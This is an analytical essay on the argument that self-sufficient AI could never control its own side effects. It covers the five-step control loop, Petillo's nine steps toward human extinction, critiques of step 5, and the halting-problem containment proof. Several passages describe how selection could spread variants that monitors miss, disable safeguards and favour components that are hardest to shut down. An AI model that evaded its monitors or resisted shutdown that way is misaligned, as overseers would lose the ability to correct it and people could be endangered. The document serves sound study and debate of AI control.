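# If a self-sustaining AI cannot control its own failures: never building it, overseeing it, or building something more limited

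## The question and the three possible responses

Self-sufficient AI is a hypothetical system of machines that would operate, repair and produce its own parts without people. A small group of writers argues that nobody should ever build one, because it could not, even in principle, keep the side effects of its own operation from eventually killing humans. Other researchers dispute this argument. Whoever is right, it is worth asking what people should do if a self-sufficient AI could not control its own failures.

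Three people come up repeatedly in this debate. Forrest Landry, who originated the argument, is a philosopher and systems designer who founded the vaporizer company Magic Flight and wrote *An Immanent Metaphysics*, according to the profile *Forrest Landry*. Remmelt Ellen learned the technical reasoning from Landry and rewrote it for a wider audience. Ellen helped launch the research programme AI Safety Camp and now coordinates its projects on stopping or pausing AI, according to Ellen's Manifund page. Will Petillo has written some of the plainest summaries of the argument. Petillo leads the onboarding team at the campaign group PauseAI and discussed that work in Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*.

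### What counts as self-sufficient

In *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen bases a definition on the phrase "self-sufficient learning machinery". Machinery is self-sufficient if it can operate and maintain its components without further dealings with humans or any related form of life. Since every component wears out, maintenance has to include making replacements. The machinery is "learning" because it keeps changing its own configuration in response to what it tracks across many different settings. Ellen uses "machinery" rather than "machine" to mean a large population of connected parts, including mines and chip factories, with no fixed boundary around any single agent. Even a very clever chatbot would not qualify, but a corporation or an economy that had automated every step of its production and upkeep would.

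Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, arrived at much the same idea while looking for a milestone less vague than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed asking whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run robots that keep the power stations and data centres working. They would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. Cotra adds that a model capable of all this is still not self-sufficient if people continue to do the physical work.

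Today's AI fails the test by a wide margin. A model that can finish a day's programming unaided still runs on chips that people fabricate, in buildings that people power and repair, and only because a company decided to deploy it. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, both roughly guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, though Cotra noted that nobody has properly worked out the figure. They agreed on little else. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is fifty years. His reasons are mostly physical: robot hands are poor, robots break down and cost a lot to repair, and chip factories depend heavily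 on knowledge that their workers have never written down.

"Failure" also has a narrow meaning in this debate. Ellen's minimum threshold for safety in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* is that conditions around the planet, as the AI changes them, stay within the range humans need to survive. A world in which machines kept everyone alive but miserable would count as safe. Ellen's earlier definitions put "long term" at over a thousand years in practice, and the later page *Limits to Control* puts it at hundreds. Fifty years of good behaviour from a self-sufficient AI would therefore not refute the claim, which makes it hard to test by observation.

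### The control loop

What would a self-sustaining AI need to stay safe? Ellen describes control as a loop of five steps. A household thermostat runs a small version of this loop.

| Step | A smart thermostat | The difficulty Ellen raises for self-sufficient AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | A sensor reads the air temperature at one spot on the wall | Local sensors miss many effects that spread across a whole environment, and noise blurs the rest |
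| Model | The device represents the room as a temperature that the boiler can raise | The surroundings may be more complex than anything the machinery can represent inside itself |
| Simulate | It estimates how long the room will take to warm up | Tiny disturbances can grow into large ones, and code the system has yet to learn depends on inputs it has yet to receive |
| Compare | It checks the estimate against a target of, say, 20 °C | Somebody has to choose which effects count and how to weigh them against each other |
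| Correct | It switches the boiler on or off | Corrections arrive late and reach only some of the effects |

A thermostat can do all of this perfectly while the boiler poisons the household. The boiler gives off carbon dioxide and, when it burns badly, carbon monoxide, and the thermostat has no sensor for either. A carbon monoxide alarm would monitor one more effect of the boiler, but someone has to know about the gas before anyone would think to install one.

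In the case of AI, *internal control* means the system's own detection and correction of effects that would harm people. Ellen argues that effects escape at every step of the loop and that the losses multiply. For illustration, if each of the five steps dealt with nine-tenths of the effects that reached it, the whole loop would deal with 0.9⁵ of them, or about 59%. The other 41% would not necessarily do any damage; most of what a thermostat ignores, for example, is harmless. Ellen grants that every method of control is incomplete. For him, the issue is whether the available control is at least as great as the control needed.

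Most of the disagreement is about that comparison. One reader of Petillo's 2024 summary of the argument, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, objected that small errors need not build up into a breakdown, and that people, for all their flaws, run many systems with very low failure rates. Petillo replies in a follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, that this success concerns a different kind of error. Aircraft engineers have become good at stopping jets from crashing, but they have done much less about how jet travel affects society or where the technology goes next. Petillo's other example is the plough, whose inventors wanted more food but also helped bring about dense populations, entrenched elites and large-scale war.

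The distinction is real, and it is the same one as in the thermostat and boiler example, on a larger scale. But the jet example is weak evidence of a limit. Petillo acknowledges that engineers made comparatively little effort to control the wider effects, so the example shows neglect at least as much as impossibility.

### Impossible, infeasible or unproven

Writers who say that advanced AI "cannot be controlled" may mean any of three things, and the differences decide what follows for policy.

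They may mean, as Landry and Ellen do, that control is impossible in principle, so no design would achieve it. *Limits to Control* defines a fundamental limit as an absolute one, rooted in physics or in how a system signals information, and distinguishes it from practical obstacles. In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen compares an AI that stays safe forever with a perpetual motion machine. Better bearings cannot make such a machine work, because conservation of energy rules it out. Ellen expects some readers to object that nobody can be 100% certain even of a physical law. He considers this a quibble, because nobody should stake humanity on the hope that a principle whole sciences rely on will turn out false.

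"In principle" can have an even stronger meaning. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* (2025), Ellen asked other researchers what they meant by the phrase. One answer was that an unsolvable problem has no solution in any possible world. For Ellen's argument, a limit that holds under the physics of our world would be enough.

A second possibility is that control is infeasible in practice because people will not find a solution in time, even though one exists. Ellen quotes a 2022 statement of this position by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. Yudkowsky listed problems that the field was not on course to solve on its first critical try, but said expressly that he was not claiming they were impossible in principle. Pessimism about the field's progress is therefore no evidence that someone shares Landry's view.

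The weakest claim is that nobody has shown that AI can be controlled. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI's admission in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent AI and that new breakthroughs would be necessary. The admission concerns the methods of that year, and asking for breakthroughs assumes that they might come. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a problem may be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, and that nobody yet knows which of these describes AI control, though he goes on to argue that it is unsolvable. Developers cannot point to a demonstration that control is possible, but the lack of one does not establish that it is impossible.

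If control is merely unproven, a government could forbid self-sufficient AI until somebody proves it can be controlled. If control is out of reach for now, a delay gives researchers time to work on it. Waiting is pointless only if control is impossible in principle. Petillo's summary similarly bases policy on how difficult safety is: leave the market alone if it is easy, search hard for solutions and perhaps slow development if it is difficult, and stop if it is impossible. Petillo then treats "unreasonably difficult" the same as impossible, so a practical judgement can lead to the most drastic policy. That may be defensible, but practical difficulty, unlike a logical contradiction, can ease over time.

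Petillo's summary reports a claim of the strongest kind, but in it Petillo tries only to show that the claim is plausible and declines to say whether it is true. Even a proof that control must be incomplete would not show that the uncontrolled effects would kill anyone. To argue that they would, Landry and Ellen rely on *substrate-needs convergence*, the claim that selection will lead self-sufficient AI, whatever its goals, to create the conditions its hardware needs, and that people cannot survive those conditions.

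### Control from inside and from outside

*External oversight* means that people and institutions outside an AI system monitor it, correct it or shut it down. Similarly, a resident who smells fumes from a boiler is outside the thermostat's control loop and can close the gas valve whether or not the thermostat has the right sensor. People may still be able to inspect or switch off an AI system that does not need them, at least for a while.

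One commenter under *Designing for perpetual control* asked Ellen whether he meant control of the AI by humans or by the AI itself. The commenter thought that humans could not control something much more intelligent for long. Ellen answered that the distinction made no difference for his purposes, as long as people could set the system up at the start so that it would not later destroy them. His argument therefore concerns safeguards that people build in before the system begins to run itself. An impossibility result about those safeguards does not automatically cover an inspector who returns every year with the power to shut the system down. Extending it to inspections would require a further argument about what inspectors can notice and how quickly they can act.

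Ellen writes about influencing the machines "from the outside", by which he means offering them labour or some other benefit so that they have a reason to keep people around. That would be a bargain with the system rather than oversight, which requires the power to correct it.

### Three responses

One response is a *permanent ban* on building self-sufficient AI. Petillo reaches this conclusion in the introduction to a series of posts on the theory of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, arguing that if no such system can be compatible with biological life, the only safe course is not to build one. *Lenses of Control* allows that regulators might move the exact lines as the science improves, but they are meant to mark a boundary that AI must never cross. A pause, by contrast, ends on a set date or when developers meet some condition.

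Another response is to rely on external oversight. People would continue developing capable AI but keep the means to monitor it, correct it and turn it off. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defends the general position that AI should remain under responsible human oversight, citing 15 pieces of evidence of misaligned values and other risks in recent AI.

The remaining response is *bounded AI*, meaning AI whose designers limit its autonomy, running time, scope or ability to maintain itself. One example is narrow AI as Ellen describes it, a model that works in a single domain and whose code changes only when human engineers update it. Others would be an agent that shuts down after a fixed period, or a factory robot that cannot make its own spare parts. The impossibility argument is about machinery that sustains itself, so the designers of bounded AI would try to build something to which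 the argument's premises do not apply.

Governments could combine the three responses. A law might permanently ban self-sufficient AI, permit bounded systems and require inspections to check that they stay bounded. The hard case is a network of machines that people supervise but that could run without them. Supporters of oversight might accept such a network, but a permanent ban would forbid it and a designer of bounded AI would avoid building it.

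## The argument that self-sufficient AI would drift toward killing people

A self-sufficient AI would always be replacing worn parts and learning new code. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen bases the argument for substrate-needs convergence on this turnover. The replacements will not all match the originals, and some differences will affect how long a part lasts or how many copies the factories make. Parts that happen to bring about the conditions for their own upkeep and copying will become more common, even if nobody intends this and no program has it as a goal.

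Suppose, for instance, that one version of a maintenance program orders slightly more spare parts for the machines that run it. Those machines stay in service longer, so the version ends up on more machines. If its numbers relative to the other versions grow by 1% with each round of replacement, it goes from one copy in a million to half of all copies in about 1,400 rounds, or 27 years at a round a week. If the AI's monitors find and delete 2% of this version's copies in every round, it dwindles instead. Even weak monitoring can therefore outweigh a small advantage if it checks for the right thing, but a version that the monitors don't detect as a problem spreads at the full rate.

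Ellen claims that the chance of human extinction approaches certainty for as long as a self-sufficient AI persists in some form. He distinguishes this claim, convergence, from uncontainability, the weaker claim that no method can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below an acceptable limit.

Substrate-needs convergence also differs from *instrumental convergence*, a much better-known idea in AI safety. AIs with very different goals might all plan to acquire computing hardware, because more hardware would help almost any of them plan. Ellen describes this as internal optimisation for explicit goals. Substrate-needs convergence is external selection for needs that are in nobody's plan. When one reader took the machines' physical needs to be a kind of incentive, Ellen objected to the word, arguing that small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn the filaments on their forelimbs into feathers.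 Engineers could in theory remove every dangerous plan from an AI and still face selection among its parts. Petillo, in *Lenses of Control*, connects the two ideas by saying that selection gives the system an implicit value, its own expansion, which eventually overrides the values its designers gave it.

Ellen illustrates the takeover with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats attracted to the smell of cat urine. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. A tiny piece of code has redirected a far more capable animal. Ellen notes that, unlike the parasite, a variant that takes over part of an AI need not harm its host and may help it grow. For the machinery, the parasites would be the people whose safeguards slow it down. Ellen likens such a safeguard to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and he expects selection to remove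 the safeguard.

### Petillo's nine steps

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo breaks the argument into nine steps so that critics can say which one they reject.

| Step | What it claims | What kind of claim it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model, simulate, judge and act on its surroundings | Mostly conceptual: a model leaves things out |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it did not foresee | Empirical, and hard to doubt |
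| 3 | Among those effects are new parts or programs that push for growth more than the AI intended | Empirical |
| 4 | Such parts spread at the expense of parts that serve the original goals | Close to true by definition, given variation and copying |
| 5 | Stopping this takes more control than any system can have | A comparison of two quantities, presented as a matter of principle |
| 6 | Parts and goals that serve their own persistence gradually replace the rest | Follows from steps 3 to 5 |
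| 7 | Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions | Empirical |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Empirical |
| 9 | The AI eventually destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with | The conclusion |

Steps 1 and 2 say nothing about harm. They establish that surprises will happen, which few critics dispute.

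Step 3 requires more, because selection depends on both variation and inheritance. Petillo lists several sources of variation besides random damage such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit: code learned from new inputs, small differences in how factories assemble hardware, and old components connected in new ways. With so many sources, some variants will plausibly favour growth. But a quirk that appears in one factory and disappears with the next software update can't accumulate further changes, so the argument also depends on variants that last and get copied faithfully.

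Petillo considers step 4 uncontroversial and adds that a part wholly devoted to growth will outcompete one only partly devoted to it. This goes too far, because a part that grows by starving the power station also shuts itself down. Petillo also makes a comparison with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, though some survive and kill the body. Bodies have these defences because animals without them left fewer offspring. A population of machines might acquire similar defences against parts that wreck the machinery, but nothing comparable would remove parts that wreck only the conditions people need. The cancer analogy is therefore a reason to worry about growth that harms people and leaves the machines unharmed, but not a reason to expect runaway growth in general.

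### Step 5: the control needed and the control available

Nearly all of the argument depends on step 5. Petillo writes that the control needed to protect the AI's original goals from selection is "strictly greater" than the most control available to "any system of any type". The gap is supposed to be a difference in kind, so a cleverer AI could not close it. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked where the proof was, Ellen replied that people would have to understand the argument's outline before a formal version could help them. Petillo and Ellen do give several informal reasons for believing step 5.

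Ellen's main reason is that selection and control are both feedback loops, but selection works through far more effects. Control works only through effects that the machinery can detect and correct, while selection works through any physical effect that changes whether a part survives or gets copied, including effects that nobody has measured.

That much seems right, but it does not establish step 5, because a wider range of effects does not necessarily have a stronger influence on the outcome. Engineers who run a dam track almost nothing of what the water is doing, and the dam holds because they track the few things that could break it. Ellen would have to show that some of the effects outside the control loop are lethal to people, that selection amplifies them, and that the machinery cannot detect them in time. He instead asks doubters to show that the selection is simple enough for the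 machinery to model. That would be a fair demand of anyone who promised that self-sufficient AI will be safe, but someone who says only that the impossibility is unproven does not have to meet it.

Petillo's reason is that greater intelligence may do little to make the world more predictable. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts the future of a galactic civilisation. Asimov justifies this by analogy with a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the chaotic motions of its molecules average out. Petillo thinks the world may be more like three bodies orbiting one another. A computer can easily simulate such orbits, but any error in the starting positions grows exponentially. If the error doubles every month, measuring the positions a thousand times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only about ten months.

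Petillo takes this further in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*. People who expect AI to go well tend to picture a clever robot, or a puppet-master whose factories and machines all obey. Petillo argues that a self-sufficient AI would be more like Seldon, with superb models but able only to nudge events gently, and without the smooth averages that Asimov gave him. One reader answered that chaos has bounds. We can't forecast New York's weather a month ahead, but we can be nearly certain that five hundred tornadoes will not level the city, and builders can make towers that withstand almost any weather there. Petillo accepted this as a real point of disagreement and asked whether the bounds stay narrow when the AI releases a new technology and the consequences alter what the AI learns and values.

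Another problem with the three-body comparison is that it shows the limits of a forecast made once and never revised, whereas a control system repeatedly measures and corrects. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that a small disturbance would quickly throw them out of control if a computer did not correct them many times a second. The computer only has to correct errors faster than they grow, which does not require knowing where the aircraft will be in an hour. However, frequent correction does not help with effects that the system does not measure or cannot reverse, and step 5 depends on such effects.

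*Lenses of Control* tries to explain where such effects come from by contrasting kinds of control. In what Petillo calls "wide-to-narrow" control, a designer understands a domain, chooses a goal within it and builds something to achieve that goal, but the result deviates a little from the design. Keeping jets from crashing is a problem of this kind. Engineers know what a working jet does, so they can tell when one is malfunctioning.

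In "narrow-to-wide" control, a designer who sees only a small part of the world solves a problem there, and the solution has consequences everywhere else. Here there is no specification to compare the results with. The consequences also change the designer. Petillo suggests that military uses of the jet probably influenced what engineers built next, and that the societies the plough helped to create then demanded more technology. To foresee all this, a designer would need a model of the whole world, including the designer running the model. The model has to simplify, and in a chaotic world the resulting errors can compound.

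Petillo thinks a self-sufficient AI would be especially exposed because it would learn in an open-ended range of new environments, and its many components would each learn different things and affect one another and their surroundings. Selection would then act constantly on every flaw in the control system, which would have to suppress every dangerous variant without fail.

However, narrow-to-wide control sometimes succeeds after the fact, when people notice a technology's unforeseen effects and reverse them. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, other scientists later found that they were destroying the ozone layer, and governments had time to phase them out. Petillo's requirement that control must never fail holds only if a single failure is both fatal and irreversible, and some failures would not be.

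Petillo's most explicit version of step 5 came in a long discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Petillo proposed the expression

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

where *y* is the AI's effect on the world (positive is good) and *x* is its capability. The exponent *a* is how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the area that it has to control grows. If *b* is greater than *a*, then *y* is negative for every *x* above 1, and it gets worse as capability rises. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, an AI of capability 0.5 scores +0.25 and an AI of capability 10 scores −90. Swap the exponents and the second AI scores +90. The model makes it very clear what the two sides disagree about, since everything turns on which exponent is larger.

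But the model also undercuts the absolute wording of step 5. The threshold is 1 only because Petillo gave both terms the same weight. If control starts out a thousand times stronger than the demands on it, then with the same exponents *y* stays positive until capability reaches 1,000. So even if complexity always grows faster than control, an AI might sustain itself safely below some threshold, which could be anywhere. Petillo answers that an AI below the threshold would be too weak to do anything important, such as stopping other people from building more dangerous AIs. That may be true, but an AI's limited usefulness doesn't support step 5, which covers "any system of any type".

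Petillo acknowledges that much of this is unproven. In the same discussion, Petillo describes the claim that complexity outpaces control as central to the theory, but says the case for it depends on mathematics beyond what Petillo understands or can write about. Petillo also calls both the exponents and the threshold factual matters. Landry is more certain but offers little more support, comparing an AI controlling the effects of its own existence to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion. A bomb has no sensors and makes no corrections, so the comparison assumes that control has already failed.

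### From growing machinery to human extinction

If step 5 holds, step 6 follows fairly easily. Petillo expects new, growth-oriented goals to be added to the old ones at first and later replace them.

Ellen illustrates step 7 in *The Control Problem* with the silicon chip. An ingot must be heated above 1,400 °C to melt. (Ellen writes "silicon dioxide", but the figure fits silicon itself.) The finished chip computes best at very low temperatures, where its wires have less electrical resistance. Human bodies tolerate neither extreme. Their carbon compounds would burn at furnace heat, and the water in their cells would freeze and expand into ice crystals below 0 °C. People need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives because their bodies run on continuous chemical reactions. Hardware is chemically inert in ordinary conditions, so it can withstand one extreme during manufacture and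 the other in operation.

This shows that machines and people have different needs, but not that those needs are incompatible. Chip makers already melt silicon in crucibles a few metres from their staff. Ellen acknowledges the problem and warns that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because machinery can measure them and keep them local. He says the danger comes from innumerable other conditions that the machinery's controls would not cover. He does not describe these in detail, although he mentions low oxygen, low water and toxic chemicals in replies to readers. Oxygen is the better example because it corrodes metal, people cannot live without it, and the atmosphere cannot be confined the way heat can.

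Petillo treats step 7 as uncontroversial, citing the heat and chemicals of chip making and the damage industry has already done to the environment. Those examples support only the weaker claim that machinery harms living things where it expands without restraint. At a large enough scale, almost any industry would be lethal, if only through its waste heat. Step 7 therefore shows much less on its own than its place in the chain suggests. The conflict depends on how far the machinery spreads, which depends on whether anything can restrain it, and that is the question in step 5.

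The claim is at least consistent about what it covers. When Petillo asked what would happen if laboratories bred living creatures to do the work of advanced AI, Ellen answered that substrate-needs convergence would not apply, or only to a limited extent, though he had other worries about such creatures.

Remmelt Ellen supports step 8 by comparing machines with people. Electric motors outperform muscles, code spreads between chips far faster than ideas spread between brains, and factories can produce hardware in days or months while a child takes decades to grow up. He grants that machines need more resources to get started, which people now provide. But biology has advantages as well. In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen notes that engineers designed the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, but that a camera does not heal or clean itself. He uses this example to show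 how thorough natural selection is, but it is also a reminder that living things still repair and reproduce themselves far better than machines do.

The conclusion in step 9 is that all biological life would be destroyed, which is a stronger claim than a fear of human extinction requires. Petillo considers whether the machinery might leave the last pockets of life alone once they were no longer worth consuming, but dismisses this as grasping at straws. In Petillo's view, sceptics have to explain why every component would leave part of the biosphere alone forever. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

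### Would the machines leave?

One reader of *The Control Problem* asked where the logical necessity was, given that the machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. A commenter called Dakara similarly suggested under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that an AI that cared about people could do as much good as possible in a short time and then leave for a distant galaxy.

In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, Petillo replies that expecting the AI to leave Earth means picturing it as a single robot that finds people tiresome. An AI that runs mines and factories in many places does not have to choose between Earth and Mars, because it can use every worthwhile site. Ellen compares hoping it will leave to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide, all together, to move to another island. Some groups might go, but those that stayed would multiply because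 they would keep the existing infrastructure and not spend resources on the journey.

This is a good answer to the idea that machinery left to itself would leave the planet, but a weaker one to an AI with a central authority that could order every component to leave and dismantle any that disobeyed. Ellen says the population as a whole would have no such coordinating mechanism, but this restates step 5, and he offers no separate evidence for it here.

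### Restraint that lasts for generations

The same reader questioned whether selection must always win, asking Ellen why parents can toilet-train an infant if nobody can persuade a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that infants depend on the adults who teach them, that human ancestors who kept clean and cooperated left more descendants, and that a child's lapse only dirties a floor. The reader then asked why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority has protected them for a very long time even though hungry people would benefit from eating them.

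Ellen replied that Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is a short time in human evolution. She added that cows are fellow mammals that need nearly the same conditions as people and give milk in return for their keep, and that some people in India do slaughter or export them. Another reader offered an economic explanation, that a family without enough land to graze a cow can let it graze on other people's. Ellen also argued that virtually all machines would have to practise restraint, because even one expanding group could kill everyone.

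The points about shared biology and mutual benefit show that the cow is a poor model for the relation between machines and people, since protecting cows burdens people less than the objection implies. But the point about time is a problem for Ellen. If 4,000 years is too short for selection to overturn a custom, Landry's 500 years looks too short as well. Ellen can answer that selection among machines would be much faster, because code copies quickly and new variants can reuse existing functions. But machinery that copies harmful variants quickly can also distribute corrections quickly, and faithful copying reduces the variation that selection needs.

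The custom of protecting cows works with far less than 100% compliance because the people who follow it outnumber and police those who do not. Whether a group of machines that abandoned restraint would kill everyone depends on whether the other machines could stop it, and Ellen assumes they could not.

Dakara's example of restraint was human fertility. Evolution favours reproduction, yet people are having fewer children in this century than in the last because they want other things. This shows that the goals of intelligent beings can outweigh selection for several generations, but not that they can do so indefinitely. Any group whose members keep having large families from one generation to the next will make up a growing share of the population.

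### Small errors and good monitors

Ellen's best reply, in the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, is to the objection that small errors need not add up. Ellen answers that this holds only if nothing selects for the harmful errors, or if the machinery corrects them completely and quickly enough. Random errors tend to cancel out, but under selection the errors that help a part spread accumulate and the others vanish, as in the case of the maintenance program. The reply is substantive because it identifies a mechanism that ordinary engineering safety can usually ignore.

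Another reply in that discussion cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight. Boeing and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented this, and Boeing had already had two crashes to learn from. One factory worker did not put the bolts in, another did not check, and the small lapses combined. But the pilots landed the aircraft and nobody died, so later safeguards contained an error that earlier ones had missed. According to the reply, control usually works and more intelligence usually improves it, but it will not work in every circumstance, every time. This claim supports step 1 more than step 5.

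A critic of *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* proposed that a large population of identical AIs could keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any copy that differed. The critic expected that with checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, practically no corrupted copy would survive until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that methods for correcting flipped bits do not extend to viruses, a neural network's false beliefs or the combined effects of an automated economy. He is right about the limits of checksums, which confirm only that a program is unchanged. An unchanged program can still do harm when its surroundings change. A self-sufficient AI also has to keep learning, so most of its software cannot stay fixed.

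A self-sufficient AI's values might still stay fixed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve entire minds, including artificial ones that would give mostly unambiguous judgements of new situations. An AI could keep such a mind unaltered and consult it before each major decision. This would address the worry about drifting values but not the worry about side effects, because the preserved mind could judge only the information it received from the AI's sensors and models.

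Other readers thought that a competent superintelligence would watch for problems. One wrote that the argument seemed to require an "incompetent superintelligence" that had neglected to monitor itself. Petillo accepted the phrase in a sense, replying that the AI's competence would be insufficient, but only because the task is impossible, so more resources would not help. This reply restates step 5 without giving a new reason to believe it.

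Dakara made more specific proposals in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* An AI could build a hundred layers of defence, each able to report faults in the others, so that selection would have to defeat them all at once. If each layer failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of all of them failing together would be one in 10²⁰⁰. But layers with the same blind spot would not fail independently. A hundred thermostats detect carbon monoxide no better than one. Ellen's *The Control Problem* adds that error correction removes only the harmful variants it detects, and the rest grow, much as resistant bacteria survive an antibiotic. Monitors with the same blind spot would therefore, in effect, select for the harmful variants they all miss.

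Dakara also suggested systems that would monitor the people themselves and shut the AI down if they came to harm. This proposal is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to foresee the cause. In the boiler example, it would be an alarm that monitors the residents' pulses instead of the gases in the room. It could still fail if the damage became apparent only after it was irreversible, or if selection had disabled the alarm. Petillo gave a related reason to doubt that an AI that discovered the danger could shut itself down. Once it had spread across the world, a general shutdown would favour the components that were hardest to switch off. An AI that had never left the laboratory would not face that difficulty. A good designer would take these objections seriously, but they do not show that every shutdown must fail.

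The AI might also avoid the danger by limiting itself. Dakara proposed that it could stop modifying itself, merge its subsystems or hold its intelligence at a fixed level. Petillo asked at what point such a system would no longer count as a superintelligence, and argued that somebody else would build an unrestricted one that would make the limited one irrelevant. Neither response shows that safety is impossible, because the first leaves open that a more limited machine might stay safe and the second is a prediction about competition.

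### Would the same argument condemn humanity?

In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo raises the objection that people cannot foresee all the consequences of what they do either, that their inventions change their motives, that competition rewards growth, and that the planet is finite. Petillo replies that people depend on the living world to survive, so they suffer when they damage it, and some of them change course. An AI on a different substrate could ruin the biosphere without ruining itself, so nothing would make it change course.

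This is a proper answer because it identifies a difference between people and machines that does not depend on step 5. It also explains why self-sufficiency matters so much to Landry and Ellen, since an AI that still needed people would share some of people's reasons to keep the planet habitable. But it shows only that people have a restraint that machines would lack. Petillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far climate change and similar pressures will affect the Earth's habitability, so even people's restraint may not be strong enough to keep the planet habitable.

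Dakara pointed out that an AI's values and security systems would also pull it back from destruction. Petillo's conclusion therefore holds, Dakara argued, only if people's dependence on nature is stronger than the forces pushing them toward ruin, and an AI's values and defences are weaker than the forces pushing it that way. Petillo replied that the theory could be true even if people destroyed themselves first, so the first condition is unnecessary. Petillo agreed that the conclusion depends on the relative strength of the forces acting on an AI, and that researchers should investigate this rather than assume an answer.

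## Attempts to prove that control is impossible

Petillo's argument depends on its fifth step, the claim that protecting people takes more control than any system can have. To prove it, someone would first have to define which machines count as self-sufficient, what their internal controls can detect and change, and which conditions would kill people. They would then have to show, from premises that hold for real machines, that no controls can keep any of these machines from eventually producing those conditions.

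Landry and Ellen need to prove that every self-sufficient AI defeats every method of control. Most of the theorems that people cite in this debate are of a much weaker kind, showing only that every method of checking AI systems misjudges at least one system. Engineers could still build a different system that their method judges correctly.

### The halting problem

The best-known attempt comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program and every input, which of these will happen. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. They imagine a perfect inspector called Harm, which examines an AI's program together with the state of the world that the AI receives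 as input, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out a command called HarmHumans.
3. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and otherwise does not.
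4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts.
5. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. To judge this version of HaltHarm, the inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

The proof is correct, but a cautious inspector could refuse to run the program because it contains the command HarmHumans, without settling Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the refusal blocks a harmless program, and nobody gets hurt. Alfonseca and colleagues count this as a failure because they define containment as stopping the AI when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Their theorem rules out an inspector that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but safety requires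 only that it stop the harmful ones. The same objection applies to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents, because a gatekeeper can keep out every dangerous program even if it fails to certify some safe ones.

The theorem also does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For a single program and input, the question has a fixed answer, and an "inspector" that always prints that answer is correct. The difficulty is knowing which answer to print. The designers need a proof about their own program, and they can choose a program with such a proof in mind. Yampolskiy cites the theorem to support his case, but notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it holds "only for arbitrary programs".

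Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its language includes a command that harms people. If the machine carried out whatever program it found in its input, no algorithm could decide, for every input, whether that one machine would do harm. But a machine can simulate every program without letting the simulated programs act on the world, and the proof relies on this when it treats T as harmless. An AI that ran programs only in isolation would meet the assumption and still be harmless on every input.

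Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program has some desirable property. It works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think it cannot help with a superintelligence, because to tackle epidemics or climate change a superintelligence would need a general-purpose language and the whole state of the world as input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem.

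Their own example shows that parts of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No single algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with five states ever stop. In 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these cases and proved that no five-state machine that stops runs longer than the existing record holder, which takes 47,176,870 steps. But the methods have to become more complicated without limit as the machines grow, and any AI is vastly larger than a five-state machine.

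Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle in their 2016 preprint. In the published version, they limited this claim to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might, at best, bring the inspector's error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

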